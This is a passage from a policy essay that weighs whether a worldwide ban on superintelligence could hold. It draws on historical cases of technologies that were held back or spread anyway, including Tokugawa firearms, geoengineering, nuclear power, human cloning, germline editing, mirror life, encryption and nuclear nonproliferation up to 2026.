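Kelly believes that the broad course of technology is inevitable, but in *Progression of the Inevitable* he concedes that convincing proof would require running history more than once and getting the same result. Simultaneous inventions are a partial substitute, because each one amounts to a small rerun with a different inventor. They are good evidence that Bell was replaceable. By the same reasoning, if one AI company stopped work on superintelligence while its competitors continued, that would probably delay superintelligence only briefly.

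A worldwide ban, by contrast, would apply to Bell and Gray at once. The Poisson model treats inventors as independent, so one person's failure doesn't affect anyone else's chances. A treaty is meant to make countries' decisions depend on one another, with each stopping because the others have. This could reduce everyone's chances together, but it could also make a breakdown worse, since one country's return to the work might lead the others to resume. The history of invention includes many people like Gray, who were ready to take a rival's place, but nobody had asked them to stop. To predict that a ban would fail, the objector needs evidence about people and governments who have agreed to stop, and about what would tempt them to start again.

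## How competition between states and firms spreads powerful technologies

The most obvious reason a government might adopt a technology it dislikes is that a rival government has it or might soon have it. Dafoe's version of this idea, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, is that military and economic competition limits which technologies and institutions survive.

The process resembles natural selection. States and firms adopt different technologies, for reasons including religion, taste and accident. Some technologies make their adopters richer or better at fighting. Everyone else can then copy the adopters, submit to them, or hold out and risk conquest or bankruptcy. The technology spreads in all these cases, and after enough rounds of competition it is nearly everywhere, even if everyone would have preferred a world without it.

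As a made-up example, suppose adopters start with 1 percent of the world's power and nobody copies them. If their power grows 1 percent a year faster than everyone else's, they will hold half of the total after about 460 years. If it grows 5 percent faster, that will take about 94 years. Copying would speed up the spread. But if other states punish adopters so heavily that their power grows more slowly than everyone else's, the technology becomes rarer.

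Firms fit this account well because they often go bankrupt. States rarely disappear, so they mostly copy their rivals. Firms also answer to a government that can fine them or close them down, while states have no government above them.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization very likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes. No world authority can reliably solve problems that require countries to cooperate, especially when national security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, so many act in their own interest and a few would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them. Bostrom thinks leaving this condition would require far more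 preventive policing and much stronger global governance. A ban on superintelligence would need some of both, though perhaps only for advanced computing.

### Rivalry and the speed of adoption

Once a weapon has spread, it is easy to explain its spread by competition. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into determinist explanations without noticing. A better test of competition's role measures competition separately from what spread.

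Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, did this for twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They had more than 80,000 observations of how fast a country was taking up a technology in a given year. They expected governments to feel more threatened when power was less concentrated in a few states, and they measured concentration with a standard index:

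*C = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]*

Here *n* is the number of states and *πᵢ* is the average of state *i*'s shares of the world's population, city population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. *C* is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. *C* ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the period.

When *C*, the concentration of power among states, was one standard deviation lower (0.24 rather than 0.28), expected adoption was 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent, or about 31 percent faster. The difference grew by about a fifth when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which do little for a country's defence.

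They explain this with a model in which established firms lobby against a new technology and consumers lobby for it. The government chooses the level of support for the technology, *s*, that maximises *3V(s) + f(s) + c(s)*. Here *f* is the value to firms, which falls as *s* rises, and *c* is the value to consumers, which increases with *s*. *V* is the country's expected payoff from disputes with other states, and it counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. In a more competitive world, each increase in *s* adds more to *V*, so the government overrides more of the firms' opposition.

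Sweden's railways are an example. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century, and private attempts to build them had failed. Some opponents said that railways would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out, more than a thousand miles away, and parliament soon approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Swedes had long known that trains could move troops, but now they were more worried about defence. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on building railways.

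This helps the objector, because Sweden ended its long refusal without being attacked. But the statistics are weaker evidence than 80,000 observations might suggest, since they cover only 188 years of one world's history. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse, which fits the theory but does not prove it.

The study is also about the adoption of existing technologies. Other countries, for example, already had railways when Sweden was hesitating over them. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and how quickly people invented the twenty technologies, though twenty is too few to rule one out. Their results are therefore better evidence of how superintelligence would spread once built than of whether anyone would build it in the first place.

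### Slow technologies and short leads

A technology can take decades to spread, even between intense rivals. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how armed forces adopted electricity, which they call a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving, can be used almost everywhere, and pays off largely through changes in other technologies. Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

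Submarines had few civilian uses and spread faster. The US Navy introduced what historians generally consider the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets.

People were also bad at guessing which uses of electricity would matter. Newspapers and inventors expected rays that could destroy armies. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who led much of the work of electrifying American warships, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Governments are unlikely to race for an advantage that their own experts can't see, although few people would now say that superintelligence has no military use.

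Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies mostly help armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to take full advantage of electricity. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

If AI follows this pattern, only a few countries will be able to build superintelligence for some time, so a ban would need to restrain fewer governments. But the ban would leave most of the AI industry in place, so a country that broke it could already have the chips and engineers. Much of the delay with electricity also came from people having to redesign equipment and learn new skills. A superintelligence might do much of that work itself, so the history of radio may be a poor guide to how quickly its builder could benefit.

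The advantage must also last long enough to be worth having. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz considered how long it might last for narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. He thought that if commercial companies kept leading the field, armed forces around the world would soon have similar systems and the first to adopt them would gain little. If the most important uses came from military research, or if computing became too expensive for all but the richest countries, the leaders could keep their advantage longer. An inventor can also lose its lead by failing to see the best use of its invention. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw its planes as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields.

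Fast copying lowers the reward for being the first to break a ban, because the violator's lead will be short. But it also means one violation could soon give many states and firms superintelligence.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the usual example of a country that gave up a powerful weapon. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon learned to make them. Warlords were fighting for control of the country, so guns spread much as Dafoe's account would predict. At the battle of Nagashino in 1575, Oda Nobunaga's gunners helped defeat the Takeda clan's cavalry. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, wrote the best-known account of what followed, *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He claimed that by the end of the century Japan almost certainly had more guns than any other country.

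The Tokugawa family won the wars and ruled as shoguns from 1603. They restricted guns without outlawing them. According to Perrin, they brought the gunsmiths under central control from 1607 and required official permission for orders, and production then fell. Japanese gunsmiths mostly kept making matchlocks for the next two centuries, while European armies adopted better designs.

Perrin gave several reasons why this lasted. Japan's large warrior class disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and valued the sword as a mark of rank. Many Japanese distrusted foreign ideas, especially Christianity, and the islands were hard to invade. The shogunate's power over the roughly 260 regional lords was probably at least as important. The lords kept their own soldiers, but the shogun had more land and troops than any of them, and he made them leave their families in his capital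 as hostages. A lord who started an arms race would have risked his family and lands.

Foreign rivals ended this arrangement. Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War alarmed Japanese officials in the early 1840s, and in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with an American squadron and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate and the lords began buying modern weapons. Within fifteen years, the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū used these weapons to help overthrow the shogunate.

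Historians dispute whether Japan gave up the gun at all. David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against wild boar and other animals. The lords also kept guns in their armouries, and schools went on teaching gunnery. Many historians think peace explains most of the decline in military use, since Japan fought no large war between 1638, when the Shimabara rebellion was suppressed, and the 1860s. On this reading, the shoguns controlled guns and had little reason to improve them, and Perrin exaggerated how far the Japanese rejected guns for cultural reasons.

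If these critics are right, Japan is a poor precedent for a ban, because the shoguns could tolerate many guns in farmhouses, while a ban on superintelligence would fail if anyone built it. The case is better evidence about competition. Hundreds of armed domains coexisted for more than two centuries without an arms race because one authority could punish any lord who started one.

Even if Perry was bound to arrive eventually, he came from outside the system, and a worldwide ban would leave no country outside it. Satsuma and Chōshū are more worrying because they were insiders who rearmed as the central authority weakened. *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern technology, gives cases this old some weight but questions whether they are relevant to the modern era. Few countries could now isolate themselves as Japan did.

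### When competition stops working

Competition makes a technology spread only if at least one capable rival is free to adopt it and can keep the advantage long enough to use it. The spread also takes time, and it stops if someone can punish adopters so heavily that they lose more than they gain.

An enforced agreement among the few states able to build superintelligence could remove most of these conditions. If they all joined, no capable rival would remain outside the agreement. Inspectors could look for large training runs, and members could respond to a violation with sanctions or force. If they stopped the violator before it built superintelligence, it would gain no advantage. A government that wanted its country to be rich and safe would then have good reason to comply, so competition would help hold the agreement together.

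Milner and Solstad suggest that limiting the spread of a technology is easier when power is concentrated, because a few strong states can coordinate better than many. They cite research showing that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology, but both kept their own nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to negotiate because the strongest states would have to give up the technology themselves.

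The objector mainly doubts that the agreement could last for generations. A country that was too poor to matter when the others negotiated the treaty might have its own chip industry fifty years later. Power also shifts among the members, as Milner and Solstad's index shows, and a state that could once punish a violation may become too weak to try. The leaders who signed will die, and their successors may resent the costs without sharing the original fear. A government might also start work on superintelligence without wanting it, because it suspects that another government has started. Competition among the members in the kinds of AI that the agreement allowed would also speed up related advances that make superintelligence easier to build.

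Supporters of a ban can answer that institutions sometimes grow stronger with age, as inspectors gain experience and governments get used to the rules. If new countries become capable of building superintelligence, the members can bring them into the agreement or deny them the chips they need. Dafoe's account does not imply that such an agreement must fail by any particular date. But the Tokugawa peace depended on a shogun who was stronger than any of his rivals and held their families hostage. The United States and China would have to keep their agreement without a stronger power to enforce it.

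## Civilian technologies that were held back, and some that could not be

Voters, regulators and scientists have also held technologies back, often without a treaty or a stronger power to enforce the decision. Such a case counts against the inevitability objection only if it is a forgone technology, meaning one that was feasible, or at least within reach, and that some actor could have built while keeping enough of the benefit to make the effort worthwhile. That actor must also have refrained for some reason other than high costs or failed attempts. Airlines gave up supersonic passenger jets, for example, but this is poor evidence of restraint because Concorde was so expensive to run.

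The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases under a similar definition. A case counts if an actor could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

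### Geoengineering

The geoengineering study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), is about spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger estimates that this could stop or reverse global warming at a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year. By mid-century, the world would gain roughly $1–10 trillion a year, about a thousand times the direct cost. Lost solar power and crop growth might cost another $100 billion a year or less.

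The gains from geoengineering look much smaller for anyone who might do it. Heninger thinks a large country would gain a net $10 billion or so a year, about 0.03 percent of American national income. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same price or less. The biggest oil companies could perhaps afford geoengineering, but they might lose important markets in the backlash. The figure for large countries may be too low, since Heninger derived it from what they now spend on climate policy and expect to gain from that policy. A country that received a tenth of the global benefit would gain at least $100 billion a year by mid-century.

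Scientists did much to hold back geoengineering. Before 2006 they published one or two papers a year on it, because the subject was taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, wrote about it, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, but neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed the work, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Governments then declined to use a method that nobody had tested.

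It is therefore hard to say whether geoengineering was feasible in the sense that matters. Dakota Gruener, whose organization has published a research plan for the field, writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) that after six decades nobody knows whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. That is partly because opponents stopped the experiments. A ban on superintelligence that stopped research early enough could leave governments similarly unsure of what they were giving up, and so less tempted.

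The restraint on geoengineering is also hard to explain by pointing to a substitute. Reflective particles could probably cool the planet within a few years, which cutting emissions cannot do. But a country that cooled the planet would cool it for its rivals too, so it would gain little advantage over them. Few countries could act alone anyway. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) calculate that lowering global temperatures by 1°C by mid-century would take a hundred or more specialized aircraft, and conclude that only the United States and China could do this over other countries' objections. Restraint has therefore depended mainly on two governments, neither of which badly wanted to go ahead.

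The restraint on solar geoengineering is now weakening, at least in research. In April 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, and Mexico's government responded by announcing a ban. Stardust Solutions, a more serious company, has raised $75 million and is developing its own particles and a way to spread them from aircraft, as Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports. It planned to begin outdoor tests as early as April 2026. A United Nations agreement on biodiversity discourages large-scale geoengineering but does not explicitly prohibit small commercial experiments, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). Stardust hopes to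 sell to governments, so it still needs a state to decide to cool the planet.

States are also paying for research. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, puts worldwide funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it public. Companies and philanthropists provided over $60 million in 2025 alone. The British government says it has no plans to use the technology, but its research agency ARIA has a £56.8 million programme that will support five small outdoor experiments. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a climate intervention summit in Reykjavik, which Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) described as the field's hesitant coming-out.

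Opposition to solar geoengineering is also growing in American state legislatures. Legal Planet's *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger* describes a surge of bills to prohibit it, and attributes the surge partly to conspiracy theories about aircraft trails. Tennessee passed such a law in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Laws that depend on a conspiracy theory may be no more durable than the taboo among scientists, which lasted for decades until one eminent scientist broke it.

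### Nuclear power

Countries made different choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from it. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy shut its four plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011. According to AI Impacts' 2023 nuclear study, that government had estimated the cost of the original decision at over €50 billion, or about €1.8 billion a year.

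Germany began closing its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last of them in April 2023. According to research Heninger cites, closing the first half of the reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth $0.2 billion a year.

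The United States kept its reactors but almost stopped building new ones. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those started in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger blames safety rules that regulators kept tightening, sometimes during construction. He estimates that under different rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year. Deaths caused by generating that fifth would fall from about 20,000 a year to about 20. Replacing natural gas instead would save far fewer lives and hardly any money.

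Germany and Italy meet the test quite well, since they had working reactors and gave them up for reasons other than cost. Barnett and colleagues' reply about substitutes is fair here, though, because Germans could burn coal instead. Humanity as a whole also did not forgo nuclear power, because France, China and others went on using it, whereas a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one country built it. AI Impacts argues in its summary of the three studies, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so limiting their number reduces the danger, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, AI regulation as successful as that of nuclear power could still fail.

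The history of nuclear power in the United States gives more reason to hope that a ban could keep costs from falling. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction. When construction slowed, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply, and the high price then discouraged further construction. A ban on superintelligence might keep *N*, the smallest effort that could produce it, high in the same way. AI Impacts doubts how far this applies to AI, because a company may be able to improve a dangerous system without selling it to many people.

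Nuclear power is now returning, partly because of AI. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, criticize the loosening of nuclear regulation to supply data centres. They report that AI companies hope to obtain 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. The campaign group Green America, in a critical account titled *How smart is AI if it uses nuclear energy?*, says that a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of the worst American nuclear accident, is due to reopen to supply Microsoft. In 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its law phasing out nuclear power, and Italy's cabinet approved a draft law to allow new plants. Restraint lasted for decades while the benefits of nuclear power were spread thinly across the public, but it weakened when a few rich companies badly wanted the electricity for themselves.

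### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. This can be much faster than an ordinary trial, which has to wait for enough people to catch the disease by chance. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials could have gotten covid vaccines licensed one to eight months sooner, saving between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. Researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

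AI Impacts attributes much of this caution to the ethics boards that approve medical research. People blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. An agency enforcing a ban on superintelligence might have similar incentives, which would help the ban last even if keeping it became a mistake.

But challenge trials are a weak example of a forgone technology. Researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, and the covid vaccines arrived without them. Grace gives a longer example of medical caution, but it also ended. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria were killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

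AI Impacts' main doubt about all three cases is whether anyone could have captured the value. Pfizer would not obviously have earned more by selling its covid vaccine two months earlier, since demand was not changing that fast. Cleaner air from nuclear plants benefits everyone who breathes it, whether or not they buy the electricity. The financial incentive to go ahead in these cases may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, so these cases are weaker evidence that a ban would hold.

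### Cloning, edited embryos and mirror life

Human reproductive cloning is probably the best example of a technology people have forgone. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Breeders now clone cattle and polo ponies, and a company in Texas will clone a customer's dog for about $50,000. Scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and a Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Yet nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person exists. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but it never produced evidence.

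Dozens of countries prohibit reproductive cloning, but no binding worldwide treaty does. A 2005 United Nations declaration is only advisory, and the United States has no federal ban. Grace observes that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even though these might make a country more competitive and there is no explicit agreement to avoid them.

Barnett and colleagues discount the case of human cloning because its benefits would arrive slowly. A government that cloned its best physicists would have to wait about 25 years for the clones to finish their education, and the clones might choose other careers. They add that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation, so its absence so far is weak evidence about which technologies people can resist.

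The reply explains well why governments have not raced to clone people. It is less convincing about private customers, such as a grieving parent or a vain billionaire, who would have what they wanted in nine months and could in some cases easily pay for it. But doctors would have to risk their careers, and the first attempts would probably cause many miscarriages and sick children, so fear of failure explains part of the restraint. Secret success is also possible, because a cloned baby would look like any other. That would do little harm to anyone else, whereas a superintelligence built in secret might end the ban.

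Germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in ways its descendants can inherit, has been held back less successfully. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, using the tool CRISPR, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the following year. Other scientists condemned him, partly because doctors already had safer ways to protect the children from their fathers' infection. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

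A 2020 survey of national policies by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly permitted it. Since 2015 the US Congress has also forbidden regulators to consider applications for such work, in a clause it must renew every year. These rules did not stop He Jiankui, but they may have discouraged imitators. Nobody else had publicly reported a birth from an edited embryo by the end of 2025. Most couples who carry a genetic disease also have little need for editing, because they can test their embryos and choose a healthy one.

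Investors are nevertheless becoming interested. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. Sam Altman is reportedly among its backers. The company said it would not try to create a baby unless research showed the method to be safe. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, wants to edit embryos to prevent inherited disease. Three professional bodies in gene and cell therapy responded to the growing interest that year by calling for a ten-year international moratorium. They asked for a delay, and many scientists who condemned He Jiankui would accept editing once it became safe. Germline editing is therefore a better precedent for a conditional prohibition than for a permanent ban.

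Mirror life is at a much earlier stage. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same version of its main building blocks. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building bacteria from the mirror-image versions. Immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria and natural predators might be unable to digest them, so they could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

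Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on mirror cells. Researchers still disagree about where to stop. Mirror-image molecules might make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but the tools for making them could also make a mirror cell easier to build. Drafters of a ban on superintelligence face much the same problem with narrow AI research.

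Mirror life does not yet pass the test, because nobody can build it and few people have much to gain from it. The people best placed to build it were also among those who warned against it. Some AI researchers have issued warnings too, but companies have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI.

### Printing presses, machines and codes

Barnett and colleagues list failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers in the sixteenth century, but Protestantism spread. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. The United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, but the software spread over the internet.

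Printing was hard to control because Europe had many rulers. A printer who could not publish in Paris could move to Geneva, where the authorities welcomed Protestant books, and smugglers could carry them back to France. A small business could also afford a press. Control did not fail everywhere, though. Protestantism never took firm hold in Spain or Italy, where the Inquisition enforced censorship. In the Ottoman Empire, which had a single ruler, no Muslim-run press opened until the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the sultans had banned printing or whether readers preferred manuscripts.

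In the eighteenth century, Britain began passing laws against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of textile machines. Customs officers could search ships for spinning machines but could not detect what a worker had memorized. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for the United States in 1789 and helped build a successful mill in Rhode Island, about twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented the machinery in England. Foreign governments and investors paid well for such knowledge. British machine makers also wanted to export, and Parliament repealed the last of the restrictions in 1843.

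Encryption was even harder to contain, because anyone could copy the software at almost no cost. Phil Zimmermann released his free program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charging him, although Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers. His supporters published the code in printed books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. Few people bought telephones with the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to listen in. In 2000 the government lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption.

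In all three cases the technology already existed, and the government that imposed the controls wanted to keep using it. Catholic kings printed their own books, British factories ran on the machines, and American banks needed encryption. None of these governments had joined an agreement under which everyone gave up the technology, so their failures are weak evidence that such an agreement would fail. They are much stronger evidence that a technology is hard to control once it exists. Like PGP, a trained AI model is a file that people can copy, so controls on a finished superintelligence would probably work no better than the controls on PGP did. A ban therefore has to stop people before they build one, while they still need a data centre that inspectors can find.

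## Weapons that states gave up, never built or built anyway

A country that gives up a weapon takes a bigger risk than one that gives up cheap electricity, because a rival may keep the weapon and use it. Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the true test of whether people can control technology. A single bomb can destroy a city, and no other weapon is nearly as destructive. Many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

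Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a yearly survey from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, puts their combined total at about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The survey estimates that the number available for use grew by about 130 in a year.

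The atomic bomb is a good example of an overwhelming advantage that people failed to forgo, although nobody had agreed to forgo it when the United States built the first one. The Americans built it in secret during a world war, largely because they feared that Germany would build one first, although Germany had scaled back its own project in 1942. The first serious attempt at prohibition was the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work and the United States would then have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and its scientists were already working on the bomb they tested in 1949. The plan failed, and a ban is evidently very hard to negotiate once one country has the weapon. That failure is weaker evidence about a ban that governments agree to before anyone has built the weapon.

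### Countries that stopped short of the bomb

Most countries that considered nuclear weapons do not have them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that at least explored the possibility. Seventeen launched a weapons programme (sixteen, according to a summary by the paper's other publisher) and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay on technological restraint, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas puts the number of programmes undertaken or considered at 31 to 38 and observes that countries abandoned most of them.

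By Bleek's count, two thirds of the countries stopped without getting a bomb, but many of them had only looked into the idea. Ten of the seventeen that launched a programme succeeded (59 percent). The counts also depend on judgement. The political scientist Hymans studied Argentina in detail and concluded that it never had a weapons project, although other researchers had listed it as pursuing one from 1978 to 1990. By contrast, he would count Yugoslavia as having had a project, because President Tito ordered one in 1974.

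Sweden began research soon after Hiroshima, and by the late 1950s it could probably have built a bomb within several years. The head of the armed forces wanted one. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and women in the party campaigned against it, so the government postponed the decision and officially allowed only research on protection against nuclear attack. Meanwhile, officers realized that a bomb would take money from aircraft and ships. The United States discouraged the project and supplied reactor technology and fuel for peaceful use. Many Swedish planners also expected American help if the Soviet Union attacked, though Sweden was neutral and had no formal guarantee. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968.

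South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six, according to the history site Bunk. President F. W. de Klerk decided to scrap them in 1989, when Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending and the bombs hindered better relations with other countries. Some historians suspect that white leaders also did not want a black majority government to inherit the weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic and security assistance. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders but later invaded, so other governments may now see that trade as a warning against giving up nuclear weapons.

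Brazil's armed forces ran a secret programme to enrich uranium and dug a deep shaft at an air base, probably for a nuclear test. Argentina also had a secret enrichment plant, which it revealed in 1983. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 they created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. If Hymans is right, Brazil was partly competing with a weapons project that did not exist. Of these cases, this one most resembles an agreement between the United States and China, because neither Brazil nor Argentina could force the other to comply. But both were under American pressure, and neither had a bomb to surrender.

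The United States put more direct pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. In the 1970s, it made South Korea choose between its weapons programme and American protection. In 1988, it made Taiwan close its programme after a senior Taiwanese scientist defected with evidence. In Western Europe, most NATO members gave up the idea of their own bombs in exchange for a say in American nuclear planning, while France built its own, according to *Сделката за ядрените оръжия, която може да спаси НАТО*, a Bulgarian report on an article by Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO.

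Many countries could do without nuclear weapons because an ally had promised to use its own on their behalf. No ally could make a similar promise with superintelligence under a worldwide ban, but governments would have less need of one while the ban held, since no rival would have a superintelligence either.

After India's nuclear test in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten other countries had the potential and incentives to follow, but Bunk counts only three that did: North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. Such warnings may have helped to prevent proliferation. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civilian nuclear industry gives a country the skills to make a bomb but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. These obstacles come largely from measures taken by people who feared that nuclear energy would spread the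 bomb. Similarly, a country with a big AI industry might have the engineers for a forbidden project, but it could lose its foreign supply of chips if it started one.

The timing of a ban also matters. A statistical study described by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research programme, found that the non-proliferation regime discourages countries from starting a nuclear programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. Governments that ban superintelligence will have to deal with countries whose companies have already started building it. The same study found that countries with advanced nuclear skills are more likely to seek a bomb but also more likely to reverse course, because they could restart easily. If AI is similar, letting countries keep their chips and engineers might make them more willing to sign a ban, but it would leave less time to react if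 one changed its mind.

### Arms control in 2026

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and those with them commit to pursuing disarmament, as the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) explains. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet, called this "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

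New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Even when in force, it only capped each side's deployed warheads at 1,550 and did not ban them. President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the limits, and no talks on a replacement had begun by December, as Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) complains. When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). After the meeting, Trump said, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them", as European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports.

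Some countries that gave up the idea of a nuclear bomb are also becoming less sure of that decision. Politicians in Poland, Germany and Sweden have discussed building one. A SIPRI researcher cited by the broadcaster DW says nuclear policy in Sweden and Finland has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine and both countries joined NATO. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, found that most of the strategic elites she surveyed in Japan oppose acquiring nuclear weapons, but that this could change if South Korea acquired them or the United States reduced its military presence.

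So far, though, the decline of arms control has not produced a tenth nuclear state. North Korea was the most recent country to join, with its first test in 2006.

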